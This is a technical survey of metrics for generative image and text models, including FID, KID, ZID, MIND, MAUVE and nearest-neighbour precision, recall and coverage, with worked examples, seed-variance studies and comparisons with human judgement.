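Suppose one feature takes the values −7, −1, 1 and 7 equally often in real images, and a generator produces only −5 and 5, also equally often. Both distributions have mean 0. The real variance is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25, and the generator's is also 25, so FID is zero even though the generator never produces any of the real values. KID is also zero, because the cubed values average zero in both cases.

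In *What FID Hides*, Hao Chen (2026) did the equivalent with pixels. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of 512 real ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 that a separate set of 512 real photographs scored against the same reference set. KID did not reveal the problem either, since both sets scored within 0.0001 of zero.

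The mean and covariance of 2,048 features contain about 2.1 million distinct numbers, and 512 small colour images have about 6.3 million pixel values that can be adjusted to match them. Matching them doesn't require the pixels to form an object. Chen also proves that any distribution with some spread shares its mean and covariance with a different distribution, so a better encoder can't remove the problem as long as the score uses only those two moments.

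The comparison may have been unfair to the real photographs, because Chen fitted the noise to the same photographs that served as the reference set, while the held-out photographs differed from them by chance. With only 512 images and 2,048 features, chance differences are large, which is why real photographs scored as badly as 58.6. But artificial features scored about as well as real ones even when Chen drew them from a fixed two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features, without fitting them to a particular sample. With 2,000 examples in each set, the artificial features had an FID of 24.5 and the real ones 24.3. With 25,000, both scores fell but stayed nearly equal, at 2.00 and 1.99.

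An ordinary image generator won't produce noise that matches 2.1 million statistics, so the experiment mainly shows that a low FID doesn't prove quality. FID can also fail on more ordinary faults. Chen imitated a loss of diversity by shrinking the spread of real features, using 200 examples and 128 features. FID gave the more collapsed set the worse score in only 27% of pairs, compared with 64% for KID and 50% for guessing.

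### ZID: a test and a direction

Chen's alternative, the Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic (ZID), uses the same pairwise similarities as KID but keeps more of the information in them. It pools the real and generated features, then separately adds up the similarities among the real examples (U_real) and among the generated ones (U_gen). It compares both totals with what they would be if the labels "real" and "generated" were assigned at random.

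If the generated images lie in a different region from the real ones, each group is more alike internally than a random group, and both U_real and U_gen rise. If the generated images bunch too tightly, U_gen rises while U_real tends to fall, at least when there are many features. A plain discrepancy such as KID in effect adds the two changes, so these opposite changes largely cancel. ZID calculates a weighted sum, which is sensitive to shifts, and also the difference U_real − U_gen. A negative difference indicates too little spread in the generated set, and a positive one too much.

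ZID does this with three measures of similarity. One ranks each example's nearest neighbours. The other two are Gaussian kernels, one with a bandwidth equal to the typical distance between examples and the other with 0.175 of that distance, to pick up unusually close pairs. Each measure gives a sum and a difference, and ZID expresses these six results in standard deviations from their expected values under random labels. It then combines them so that weak results don't average out a strong one. For example, if one result is 4 standard deviations from its expected value and the other five show nothing, the ZID score is about 7.9.

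The evaluator then runs a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the score, shuffling the labels and recomputing everything 499 times. To get the p-value, the evaluator counts the shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels, adds one, and divides by 500. For the held-out photographs, the ZID score was 0.86 and the p-value 0.328, so the test found no evidence of a difference. The noise images scored 17.2, higher than any of the 499 shuffles. Chen treats this result as descriptive only, because the noise had been fitted to the reference set. ZID also did not show whether the noise images had too little spread or too much, because the wider kernel indicated too little and the narrower one too much.

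The signed reading is more useful for real generators. Chen ran DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, at several levels of guidance. For one ImageNet class, the FID was nearly the same at the lowest level (121.0) and the highest (121.3), much like the tie between the wide and narrow generators. ZID was +44.7 at the lowest level, meaning too much spread, and −128.3 at the highest, meaning too little.

The evidence for ZID comes from Chen's own tests. In the main one, Chen altered real features in eight ways, with 200 examples in each set, and ZID detected every kind of change at least 70% of the time. Each of the twelve existing measures in the comparison had at least one kind of change that it detected no more than 8% of the time. But some of them did better than ZID on particular faults. When two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were missing, FID detected the fault 93% of the time and ZID 85%.

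The p-value can't rank models, because a sensitive test will reject any imperfect generator. DiT-XL/2, for example, got 0.002, the lowest possible value with 499 shuffles, in all 24 combinations of class and guidance. The ZID score can rank models, but only if the sample size, encoder and reference set stay the same.

### The Monge Inception Distance

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, changed what happens to the features in a different way. Their Monge Inception Distance (MIND) projects all the features onto a random direction, so that each image becomes one number. It sorts the real and the generated numbers separately, pairs them by rank, and averages the squared differences. It repeats this for 100 to 1,000 directions:

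MIND = 3d × average over directions of [ average over ranks j of (real_j − generated_j)² ]

The factor 3d, about 6,000 for Inception features, only puts the result on a scale similar to FID's.

In the example where FID and KID fail to detect a difference, the sorted real values are −7, −1, 1, 7 and the sorted generated values are −5, −5, 5, 5. The differences are 2, 4, 4 and 2, so the average of their squares is 10 instead of zero. If MIND used every possible direction and unlimited samples, it would be zero only when the two feature distributions were identical.

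Berthet and colleagues tested this protection by making 4,096 copies of one image and altering each imperceptibly to push the set's features towards the mean and covariance of the real images' features. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value and MIND to 31.1%. MIND resisted the attack better, but it still lost more than two thirds of its value even though the images still looked identical.

The practical gains are clearer. On 64 by 64 ImageNet pictures, MIND could reliably separate generated from real images with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND was also over 100 times faster to compute, not counting the time to generate the images, which makes it fast enough to run repeatedly during training.

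A MIND score doesn't show what kind of fault a generator has. For bell-shaped distributions of one feature, the average squared difference after sorting equals the FID formula, so the narrow, wide and shifted generators again get the same score. Chen tested how well scores tracked eight kinds of fault as they worsened. The average rank correlation was 0.83 for ZID, 0.53 for MIND, 0.38 for KID and 0.27 for FID. Those tests used 200 examples, far fewer than the 5,000 recommended for MIND, so they probably understate how well it can perform.

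### MAUVE, for text

For text, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, wanted one score that would fall both when a model writes things people wouldn't write and when it fails to write things they would. KL(q‖p) measures the first error and KL(p‖q) the second, but either can be infinite, as KL(p‖q) was for the model that never drew a bird. Their solution was to compare each distribution with a mixture of the two:

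r = λp + (1 − λ)q, with λ between 0 and 1

The evaluator passes human and generated texts through a language model to get features, sorts the combined features into clusters (500 by default), and counts the share of human and generated texts in each cluster. These shares stand in for p and q. Each value of λ gives a point with coordinates exp[−5 KL(q‖r)] and exp[−5 KL(p‖r)]. The points form a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. A higher score is better, and 1 means the shares are identical.

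If we use kinds of animal in place of clusters, the model without birds has a KL(p‖r) of 0.07 nats at λ = 0.5, instead of infinity, and the area under the whole curve gives a score of about 0.62. Swapping p and q doesn't change the area, so a model that produced birds when the real data had none could also score 0.62. The curve shows which error is larger, but a paper that reports only the area omits that information.

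MAUVE did well in its original tests on GPT-2. Always choosing the most probable next token, which produces repetitive text, scored 0.02. Ordinary sampling scored 0.88, and nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least probable tokens, scored 0.94. The repetitive text scored better than ordinary sampling on generative perplexity. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of how human-like the text was, compared with 0.81 for generative perplexity.

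A model that writes the same passage every time would also score badly, because all its output would land in one cluster. But if the clusters stayed the same, a model that stored one passage per cluster and produced them in the right proportions would score 1. This is the same problem as in the example of the ten perfect pictures, with 500 clusters in place of ten classes.

The errors MAUVE misses also depend on how the evaluator extracts the features. *SOL* reports that MAUVE does not detect random token replacements near the start of a text when the features come from the final position of a left-to-right language model. Averaging over all positions fixes this, but the score then stops responding once a small part of the text is corrupted. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) tests text generators on artificial data with a known distribution. It warns that MAUVE may improve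 while large errors remain, and treats the score only as a secondary check.

Researchers still use it for new models. *ELF* (2026), for example, reports a best score of 0.831 for a text generator. That doesn't mean the generator is 83% of the way to human writing. Even two samples from the same distribution need not score 1, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data. The number of texts can also affect the score. Franca and Tong found that every generator they tested scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024.

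### What a single number is still good for

A bad score is stronger evidence than a good one. If FID is clearly higher than it is between two equally large sets of real images, the means or covariances differ, and so do the distributions. But a low FID doesn't prove that the distributions match, as the noise images show. A real-to-real comparison is essential for interpreting a score, because even real photographs got an FID of 58.6, which would otherwise seem poor.

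Single numbers also work well for tracking one model while one thing changes. Chen progressively restricted the random input of StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN that generates faces, which makes the faces less varied. With 5,000 images per set, FID against the unrestricted output rose from 7.0 to 22.1 to 57.9, and KID ranked the settings in the same order. In the tests on altered features, both metrics were right at least 98% of the time when the fault was a shift, a change in linear correlations or output outside the real region. An evaluator who knows which fault to expect can use either metric to choose a setting or notice that a training run has gone wrong.

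Single-number scores such as FID and the Inception Score are a weak basis for choosing between two different models that score similarly, because one model's samples may be too narrow in range and the other's slightly off-centre. Measuring precision and recall separately can help tell them apart. Neither score can show that a model has learned to produce anything new. The original FID procedure took its real images from the training set, so a lookup table of stored training images would get a nearly perfect score.

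## Checking how stable and how valid a score is

A difference between two models' scores may come from the models, from how the evaluators measured them, or from chance. Before comparing scores, an evaluator has to fix, or at least report, the reference set, the image resizing, the encoder, the number of samples, the guidance, and the number of training and sampling seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Changing the training seed gives a different network from the same training setup, while changing the sampling seed gives different images from the same network.

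### Settings that shift the score

Inception accepts images of only one size, so evaluators have to resize all others first. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) notes that resizing can cause aliasing (jagged edges and false patterns), and that inconsistent processing can change FID regardless of the model's quality. According to Borji, resizing functions in common deep learning libraries often cause aliasing, and Parmar and colleagues released a standard procedure and code, clean-fid, to avoid it. The safest way to compare two scores is to recompute both with the same code and reference set.

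Sampling settings can have much larger effects. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) got an FID of 3.36 from the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 with 50 denoising steps and 1.92 with 250. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) lowered another image model's average FID from 34.7 to 7.4 just by tuning the guidance. Comparing a model with tuned guidance to one without it is therefore close to meaningless.

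### Retraining the same model

Most papers report one FID from one trained network. Dufour and colleagues trained the same model 25 times with different seeds to find out how much that number varies by chance. The model, SiT-B/2, is closely related to diffusion models and generates 256 by 256 images of ImageNet classes. They generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each trained copy, without guidance, and computed the FID of each of the 250 sets.

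The scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, with an average of 34.74. Resampling from one copy gave a standard deviation of 0.137, or 0.4% of the average. Retraining gave a standard deviation of 0.438, or about 1.3% of the average, 3.2 times as large. Error bars in published work usually come from resampling one network, so they leave out the larger source of variation. Drawing ten times as many sets would shrink the sampling error by a factor of about 3.2 but would not change the effect of retraining.

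Training involves three kinds of random choice: the network's initial weights, the order of the training examples, and the noise that this type of model adds to the examples at every step. Varying only the noise reproduced 77% of the full spread, varying only the initial weights 67%, and varying only the order 51%. The percentages total more than 100% because standard deviations don't simply add and the three effects overlap. With all the seeds fixed, rounding differences between runs on several processors still pushed the copies' weights 5 to 6% apart, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047.

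Researchers can't avoid the problem by reusing a good set of initial weights. When Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 choices of the other seeds, the set that was best on average came first for only 5 of the 15 choices. Combining separately trained models isn't a dependable fix either. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, found that doing this with diffusion models generally improved the likelihood but did not consistently improve FID.

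Larger models and longer training did not remove the variation. Across four model sizes and up to 2 million training steps, the standard deviation between copies stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.30%. For the largest model, the best copy needed 1 million steps to reach the score that the worst copy reached after 2 million, so changing only the seed could appear to halve the training needed.

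Tuning the guidance separately for each pair of seeds cut the relative spread on SiT-B/2 to 0.67%. It also changed which copies did best. The rankings with and without guidance had a correlation of only 0.73. An evaluator who plans to report guided scores should also use them to select models.

### Applying the threshold to published scores

Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. A gap above 1.3% is not automatically conclusive, though, because 1.3% is the standard deviation of a single score, and a difference between two scores varies more:

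√(1.3² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.84%

If the spread is bell-shaped, which fits the paper's data, two copies of the same model would differ by more than 1.3% about 48% of the time, and by more than 1.96 × 1.84, or about 3.6%, only 5% of the time. This probably explains why the paper gives stricter thresholds elsewhere, about 2% for a quick first check and 3 to 4% for reporting a gain as real without retraining.

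To apply the threshold, divide the gap between two scores by their average. These examples use FIDs that Vashist and colleagues measured for published ImageNet models:

| Models | FID | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 and JiT-H/16 | 1.63 and 1.65 | 1.2% | Inconclusive |
| JiT-H/16 and IMM (8 steps) | 1.65 and 1.69 | 2.4% | Could still be luck |
| SiT-XL/2 and DiT-XL/2 (250 steps) | 1.74 and 1.92 | 9.8% | Too large for seeds alone |

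The second pair shows why sampling error bars are misleading, since they leave out the variation between training runs. Vashist and colleagues drew three sets of images from each model and got a standard deviation of 0.01, which is small compared with the gap of 0.04. But they used one released network per model, and retraining either might have closed the gap. With five training runs of each model, the 3.6% threshold would fall to 3.6/√5, or 1.6%, and a gap of 2.4% between the averages would exceed it.

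The 1.3% figure comes from one family of models on one dataset, and Dufour and colleagues don't claim that it applies universally. Guided models may vary less. If the 0.67% spread applied to the second pair, the threshold would be about 1.9% and the gap would exceed it. An evaluator can't determine whether the gap passes without knowing how much those two models vary when retrained.

### Real photographs and the number of samples

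Vashist and colleagues also tested FID on a generator that could not be wrong. They took random subsets of the ImageNet training photographs, treated them as generated images, and compared them with the full training set of about 1.2 million:

| Real photographs in the subset | FID |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 |

The photographs in all three cases were real and came from the reference set itself, so the true distance is essentially zero and the scores are almost entirely an effect of sample size. Multiplying each FID by the number of photographs, in thousands, gives 41.3, 41.1 and 42.5, so the score is almost inversely proportional to the sample size.

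The means and covariances of a sample always differ a little from those of the distribution behind it. A perfect model's true distance is zero, so errors in either direction can only raise the estimate. The total error grows quickly with the number of features, of which Inception has 2,048, because every pair of features has a covariance to estimate. For a perfect model with independent, normally distributed features of standard deviation 1, compared with an exactly known real distribution, the expected FID from 10,000 samples is about 0.004 with 10 features and 0.26 with 100.

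*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for bell-shaped features, the worst-case average error, or bias, grows with the square of the number of features and is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The random variation around that average is much smaller, so repeated evaluations can agree closely with each other and all be too high.

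Using the same number of samples for both models helps but doesn't solve the problem. Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the bias depends on the model, so one model can score better just because its bias is smaller. In the simple case above, the part of the bias that comes from the covariances is proportional to the spread of the model's output, so a less varied model gets an unfair advantage. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an artificial case with 2,048 features in which FID consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples. They also proved that no estimator of FID is unbiased for every pair of distributions.

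An evaluator can still remove most of the bias. Chong and Forsyth compute the score at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample, using the approximation

FID from n samples ≈ true FID + a/n

where a is an unknown constant that depends on the model. Two sample sizes are enough to solve for both unknowns. The real subsets of 10,000 and 50,000 give

(50 × 0.85 − 10 × 4.13) / (50 − 10) = 0.03

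which is close to the correct answer of zero. Chen and colleagues extended the method to cancel further terms in the error. On ImageNet, one of their versions was about as accurate with 10,000 samples as Chong and Forsyth's was with 50,000. The true values were unknown, so they judged accuracy against corrected estimates from 300,000 samples. A corrected score is not comparable with the uncorrected ones in most papers, because it will usually be lower for the same model.

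These results also show how well a lookup table of training images would do. If it stored 50,000 photographs, about 4% of the training set, and returned each one once, its FID would be 0.85. Only four of the more than 30 model configurations that Vashist and colleagues evaluated scored lower, and all four had trained with a Fréchet distance as their objective. A set of 50,000 that contained only 20,000 different photographs, with exact copies making up the rest, scored 1.82, still better than DiT-XL/2's 1.92. A low FID therefore doesn't establish that a model covers most of the real variety.

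### Agreement with human judgement

A difference can be far too large for luck and still be misleading. SiT-XL/2 beat DiT-XL/2 by almost 10% on FID. But when Vashist and colleagues computed the same kind of distance using DINOv2, an encoder that learned from a large collection of images without labels, SiT-XL/2 scored 151 and DiT-XL/2 scored 109, which reversed the order. (The two scales are different, and a DINOv2 distance of 109 isn't worse than an FID of 2.)

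The main evidence on which encoder to trust comes from Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedrooms or faces. More than 1,000 paid participants judged images one at a time as real or generated, giving 207,000 responses. Each model's score was its human error rate, the share of images that participants got wrong, so a higher rate means more convincing images.

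Diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, where they did about as well as GANs. Yet GANs often had better FID scores. Outside CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between human error rates and any common measure that used Inception features. At least for these models, the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of distance. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 largely fixed the disagreement, while replacing FID's formula with KID's made little difference because, with the same encoder, FID and KID ranked the models almost identically.

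Stein and colleagues found that the diffusion models' worse FIDs were not due to less varied output. They checked this because FID also depends on diversity, which the participants did not judge. When they measured the variety within each ImageNet class, GigaGAN, for instance, was further from the real data's diversity than most of the diffusion models, but had a better FID. They also found that people had not mistaken unusual real photographs for fakes.

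Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues had already found a likely cause in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022). The ImageNet classes that Inception learned include seat belts and bow ties, but none for people or faces. They mapped which parts of a generated portrait affected FID most and found that these were mostly outside the face.

They then improved FID without improving any images. They sorted generated pictures by Inception's top predicted class and discarded some so that the mix of classes matched that of the real pictures. FID fell by 8 to 11% on five datasets. For faces it fell from 5.30 to 4.70, several times the difference that random seeds would explain. When measured with CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, the distance for faces fell by only 0.7%. The same thing can happen by accident. FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator was pretrained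 on ImageNet, reached an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's although people rated its images worse.

### Where DINOv2 distances still mislead

*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) supports using DINOv2 but also shows where it is weaker. For each dataset, it calculates the correlation between the Fréchet distance and the human error rates from Stein and colleagues' benchmark. A perfect measure would score −1, because a smaller distance should go with more human mistakes.

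| Dataset | Inception features | DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | +0.37 | −0.76 |
| Bedrooms | −0.15 | −0.93 |
| Faces | −0.61 | −0.50 |

On ImageNet, models with better FIDs tended to fool people less. When DINOv2 replaced Inception as the encoder, models with better scores tended to fool people more, but for faces DINOv2 was no better than Inception. There were only nine face models, so both of the face correlations could be due to chance. Not every encoder trained without labels has DINOv2's advantage, since SimCLRv2 had a correlation of +0.52 on ImageNet, which is in the wrong direction.

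Ristori and colleagues propose a score that uses no outside encoder. They train a new classifier to tell one model's images from real ones, then combine its accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels influenced its decisions. The score's correlation with human error was much better than DINOv2's for faces (−0.90), but worse on ImageNet (−0.69) and CIFAR-10 (−0.77).

Changing the encoder doesn't remove the variation between training runs. When Dufour and colleagues rescored their 25 copies with DINOv2, retraining moved the distance 4.8 times as much as resampling, although the relative spread was a little smaller, at 0.86%. The two encoders ranked the copies almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, so the copies that scored better were probably slightly better models and not just better suited to Inception.

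A second encoder is most useful when a developer has optimised a model for the first. In Vashist and colleagues' comparison, JiT-H/16 had an FID of 1.65 and a DINOv2 distance of 80. A one-step version, trained to reduce the Fréchet distance on Inception features, had an FID of 0.39, about what 100,000 real photographs would score if the pattern in the subsets continues. Its DINOv2 distance rose to 124. Another model, pMF-H/16, improved on both measures after the same kind of training, so the method doesn't always cause this problem. FID improved in both cases, so it could not have distinguished them on its own. If developers start training on DINOv2 features, DINOv2 distances will also stop being an independent check.

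DINOv2 distances also seem to weight realism more than variety. Stein and colleagues compared DiT at two guidance levels. Strong guidance made the images within each class noticeably more alike, but people found them more convincing. The DINOv2 distance got worse, yet the strongly guided model still scored very well compared with the other models. An evaluator who relied on that score could miss a considerable loss of diversity.

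Like FID, the DINOv2 distance compares only means and covariances. Vashist and colleagues point to Priming-L, which had a better DINOv2 distance than DiT-XL/2 (88 against 109). When they measured how far each image was from its nearest neighbour in the other set, DiT-XL/2 did better in both directions, though only slightly in one (53.91 against 54.09). They proposed this nearest-neighbour measure themselves and did not test it against human judgement, so the example shows that the two measures disagree but not which one is right.

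## Measuring fidelity and diversity separately

FID and the DINOv2 distance each combine two kinds of error: samples that look wrong and kinds of real examples that the model fails to produce. Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall in the region where real data lie. Recall is the share of real samples that fall in the region where the model's output lies. Evaluators have to estimate both regions from samples, and the many versions of these metrics differ mainly in how they do this.

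### Precision and recall from nearest neighbours

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues published the usual method in 2019. The evaluator runs both sets through a feature encoder and then:

1. finds the distance from each real example to its kth nearest neighbour among the other real examples
2. draws a ball of that radius around each real example, and treats all the balls together as the real region
3. counts the share of generated samples that fall in at least one ball, which is the precision
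4. swaps the two sets and repeats the steps, which gives the recall.

With k = 1 and four real points on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, each point's nearest neighbour is 1 away. The four balls therefore have radius 1 and together cover −1 to 4. If the generated points are 0.5, 1.5, 3.9 and 8, only the first three fall inside, so precision is 3/4.

If we now add one real outlier at 11, its nearest neighbour is the point at 3, so its ball has a radius of 8 and runs from 3 to 19. The generated point at 8 is now inside a ball, and precision rises to 1 although the model hasn't changed.

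Recall has the same weakness when the outlier is a generated point. Suppose a model produces 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 20. Three of its outputs are nearly identical and the fourth is far from every real point. But the ball around 20 has a radius of 19.8, so it contains the real points at 1, 2 and 3, and recall is 1.

### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed density and coverage in 2020 to reduce the influence of outliers. Coverage uses balls only around the real points and is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated point. For the model that produced 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 20, the balls around 0 and 1 contain generated points but those around 2 and 3 don't, so coverage is 0.5. This is a more sensible result than a recall of 1.

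Density replaces precision. Instead of checking whether a generated point is in any ball, it counts how many real balls contain the point:

density = (total count over all generated points) / (k × number of generated points)

With k = 5, a generated point that lies only in an outlier's ball adds 1/5 instead of 1. With k = 1, it adds the full 1, so the outlier's effect isn't reduced. In the example on the line, adding the outlier at 11 raises density from 1.25 to 1.75. Density isn't a proportion, since it can exceed 1.

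The choice of k determines what a perfect score looks like. Suppose the model is perfect and the two sets are equally large. Each neighbour of a real point is then equally likely to be real or generated, and the point counts as uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours are all real. So

expected coverage of a perfect model ≈ 1 − (1/2)^k

which is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.875 for k = 3 and 0.97 for k = 5. Vashist and colleagues measured the coverage of iMF-XL/2, a one-step image generator, using Inception features and 10,000 images in each set. They got 0.50, 0.88 and 0.97, so on this measure the generator was indistinguishable from a perfect one. Its precision was 0.52 with k = 1 and 0.95 with k = 10. A precision of 0.52 sounds poor, but real photographs scored 0.51 with k = 1. These scores mean little unless the evaluator reports k and a real-to-real comparison.

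### Alpha-precision and beta-recall

Ordinary precision and recall depend only on where the two distributions lie, not on how much probability they put in each place. In the cat example from Alaa and colleagues, a model that draws mostly caracals gets perfect precision and recall as long as it sometimes also draws the common breeds. Their α-precision and β-recall are meant to detect wrong proportions and limit the effect of outliers.

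Let the α-support be the smallest region that holds a share α of the real data. With α = 0.9, it holds the most typical 90% of real examples and leaves out the rest as outliers. The α-precision, P_α, is the share of generated samples in that region. A perfect model puts 90% of its output there, and more generally P_α = α for every α. The integrated score is

1 − 2 × average over α of |P_α − α|

A model that produces only the single most typical kind of example has P_α = 1 for every α above zero. Its average gap is therefore 1/2 and its score is 0, while its ordinary precision would be 1. β-recall reverses the roles and measures the share of real examples that the most typical fraction β of the generated samples covers.

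To estimate the α-supports, Alaa and colleagues train a network that maps the real data into a ball, with typical examples near the centre. The α-support is a smaller ball with the same centre. This is convenient but loses information, because α-precision depends only on distance from the centre. A model whose outputs all lay on one side of the centre, at the right distances, would have perfect α-precision, and we would need β-recall to detect the fault.

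In one test, they generated 1,000 images of each handwritten digit and gradually replaced the digits 1 to 9 with more zeros. Ordinary precision and recall did not change until only zeros remained. Integrated β-recall fell steadily, while α-precision stayed level, as it should when the images are still realistic. They also used four generators to make artificial versions of the records of 99,557 Brazilian COVID-19 patients, then trained a model on each version to predict which real patients would die. The generator with the best ordinary precision led to an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the one with the best integrated α-precision led to 0.79. This result is useful, but it comes from only four generators.

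### Sanity checks on six pairs of metrics

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar tested six pairs of metrics, including α-precision and β-recall, which the latter two had helped create. They started from six requirements. A metric should have a clear purpose, such as giving interpretable information about how real and generated data differ. It should have few settings to choose, need no more real data than is available, and have clear upper and lower bounds. Harmless changes, such as a change of units, should not affect it, and it should be fast enough to compute.

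They then built 15 artificial set-ups in which the right behaviour is known. In one, both distributions are bell-shaped and the generated one slides past the real one. A metric passes on purpose if its score peaks where the two coincide and is at least 0.2 lower at either end. It passes on bounds if the score is within 0.05 of 1 at the peak and of 0 at the ends. Many set-ups come in versions with 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and a metric has to pass in all of them. Most use 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points, and a program checks the averages of ten repeats. Each metric gets 30 pass-or-fail marks in total, and counting the passes gives:

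| Pair | Main change from ordinary precision and recall | Fidelity metric, passes out of 30 | Diversity metric, passes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | (none) | 11 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | Counts balls, and draws them only around real points | 18 | 13 |
| α-precision and β-recall | Compares proportions as well as regions | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | Requires several neighbours from the other set, not just one | 10 | 13 |
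| Symmetric precision and recall | Takes the lower of two versions, with balls around either set | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | Uses one radius for all balls, with credit fading towards the edge | 13 | 10 |

Density did best but still failed 12 times. β-recall failed both checks in which a model gradually loses nine of ten clusters, even though it had handled the similar test with digits.

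No metric passed the main check for a large fault in one feature among many. In this check, the generated data differ from the real data by six standard deviations in one feature and match in up to 1,000 others. With 1,000 matching features, two real points are typically about 44.7 apart, and a real and a generated point are about 45.1 apart. The fault changes the distances by less than 1%, so it is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation of the other features. This matters for patient records, where one column of impossible values can make a dataset unusable.

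Some other failures are less worrying. In one set-up, the data fill two cubes that overlap in 20% of their volume, so every metric should give 0.2, but none did. In 64 dimensions, this overlap requires an offset of only 2.5% of the cubes' width in each direction. The offset moves each point by about 0.2 cube widths, while two random points in the same cube are about 3.3 cube widths apart. A metric that uses distances can hardly detect this shift, and someone evaluating images may not care about it.

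Räisä and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that simple set-ups isolate one fault at a time and have a known right answer, and that a metric which fails in many simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. The second is that some checks may be irrelevant or flawed. They reply that every metric failed so many checks that one would have to discard a large number of them for any metric to pass. The third is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. They agree, and don't want reviewers to reject new metrics for failing a few checks, but they think users need to know which faults a metric misses.

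The last point suggests that an evaluator should check each metric for the faults that matter in the application, rather than rank metrics by their total marks, which overlap because most set-ups produce two. For example, Räisä and colleagues advise against ordinary precision and recall if outliers are likely. They also conclude that no current metric can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. Integrated α-precision reached only about 0.5 for identical distributions in 64 dimensions, a value that indicated bad data in fewer dimensions. Density sometimes rose to around 200 for distributions that did not match.

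### Two pentagons and the Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues argue that the balls themselves are the problem, because they extend far beyond the real data. In their example, the real data are the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The generated data are the corners of a second pentagon, turned by 36 degrees and about 12% larger, plus a point at the centre.

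With k = 1, the balls around the real corners have a radius of 1.18. Each generated corner is 0.66 from the two nearest real ones, and the central point is 1 from all five, so every generated point is inside a ball. Precision, recall, coverage and the symmetric versions are all 1, and density is 2.5. The means and covariances also match, so the Fréchet distance is zero. You can't tell from these scores alone that the real and generated points differ, though an evaluator who knew that a perfect model has a coverage of about 0.5 at k = 1 might find them suspiciously high.

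The same thing can happen with photographs. Vashist and colleagues added increasing noise to 5,000 images from LAION, a large web collection. With DINOv2 features and k = 3, precision and recall stayed at 1.00 even when the damage was easy to see. Coverage ended at 0.99, and density fell from 1.21 to 1.18.

Their alternative is the Chamfer distance, the nearest-neighbour measure on which DiT-XL/2 beat Priming-L. It does not use balls. Chamfer-fidelity is the average distance from each generated sample to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-coverage is the average distance from each real sample to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both, and zero is perfect. For the pentagons, Chamfer-fidelity is about 0.72 and Chamfer-coverage about 0.66. For the degraded photographs, Chamfer-fidelity rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0 as the noise increased.

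The distortion test is weaker evidence than it looks because the reference set contained the undamaged original of every degraded image. A slightly damaged copy will usually fall in the ball around its original, but a generator's output has no such original. The result also depended on the features. When Vashist and colleagues repeated the test with ImageNet photographs and Inception features, density fell by 18%, from 1.13 to 0.93, while Chamfer-fidelity rose by 20%.

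They have better evidence that recall doesn't detect wrong proportions. They used real photographs in place of a model's output and increased the share of images from 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, starting at 10% and ending at 90%. Recall rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74, although the set had become far less balanced. Chamfer-coverage got worse, as it should, going from 10.09 to 11.14. Recall did fall, to 0.36, when they removed the other 900 classes. Recall was also exactly 0 for a set with five exact copies of every image, because each image's three nearest neighbours are its own copies, which gives every ball a radius of zero.

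The two Chamfer distances can reveal differences between actual generators that FID does not show. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 had similar FIDs (2.09 and 1.92), but DiT-XL/2 was much better on Chamfer-fidelity (58.0 against 76.2) and Chamfer-coverage (53.9 against 62.6). Because each score is an average over individual images, an evaluator can also list the generated images farthest from any real one, or the real images that a model covers worst.

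### Where the Chamfer distance misleads

As with FID, even a perfect model gets a Chamfer distance above zero, and the score depends on the number of samples. When Vashist and colleagues enlarged a set of real photographs from 10,000 to 50,000, Chamfer-coverage improved from 10.57 to 9.56. They regard this as an advantage, because more samples cover the data more densely. But Räisä and colleagues want a metric to stabilize after about 1,000 examples, and a score that keeps improving can't be compared across papers that used different sample sizes.

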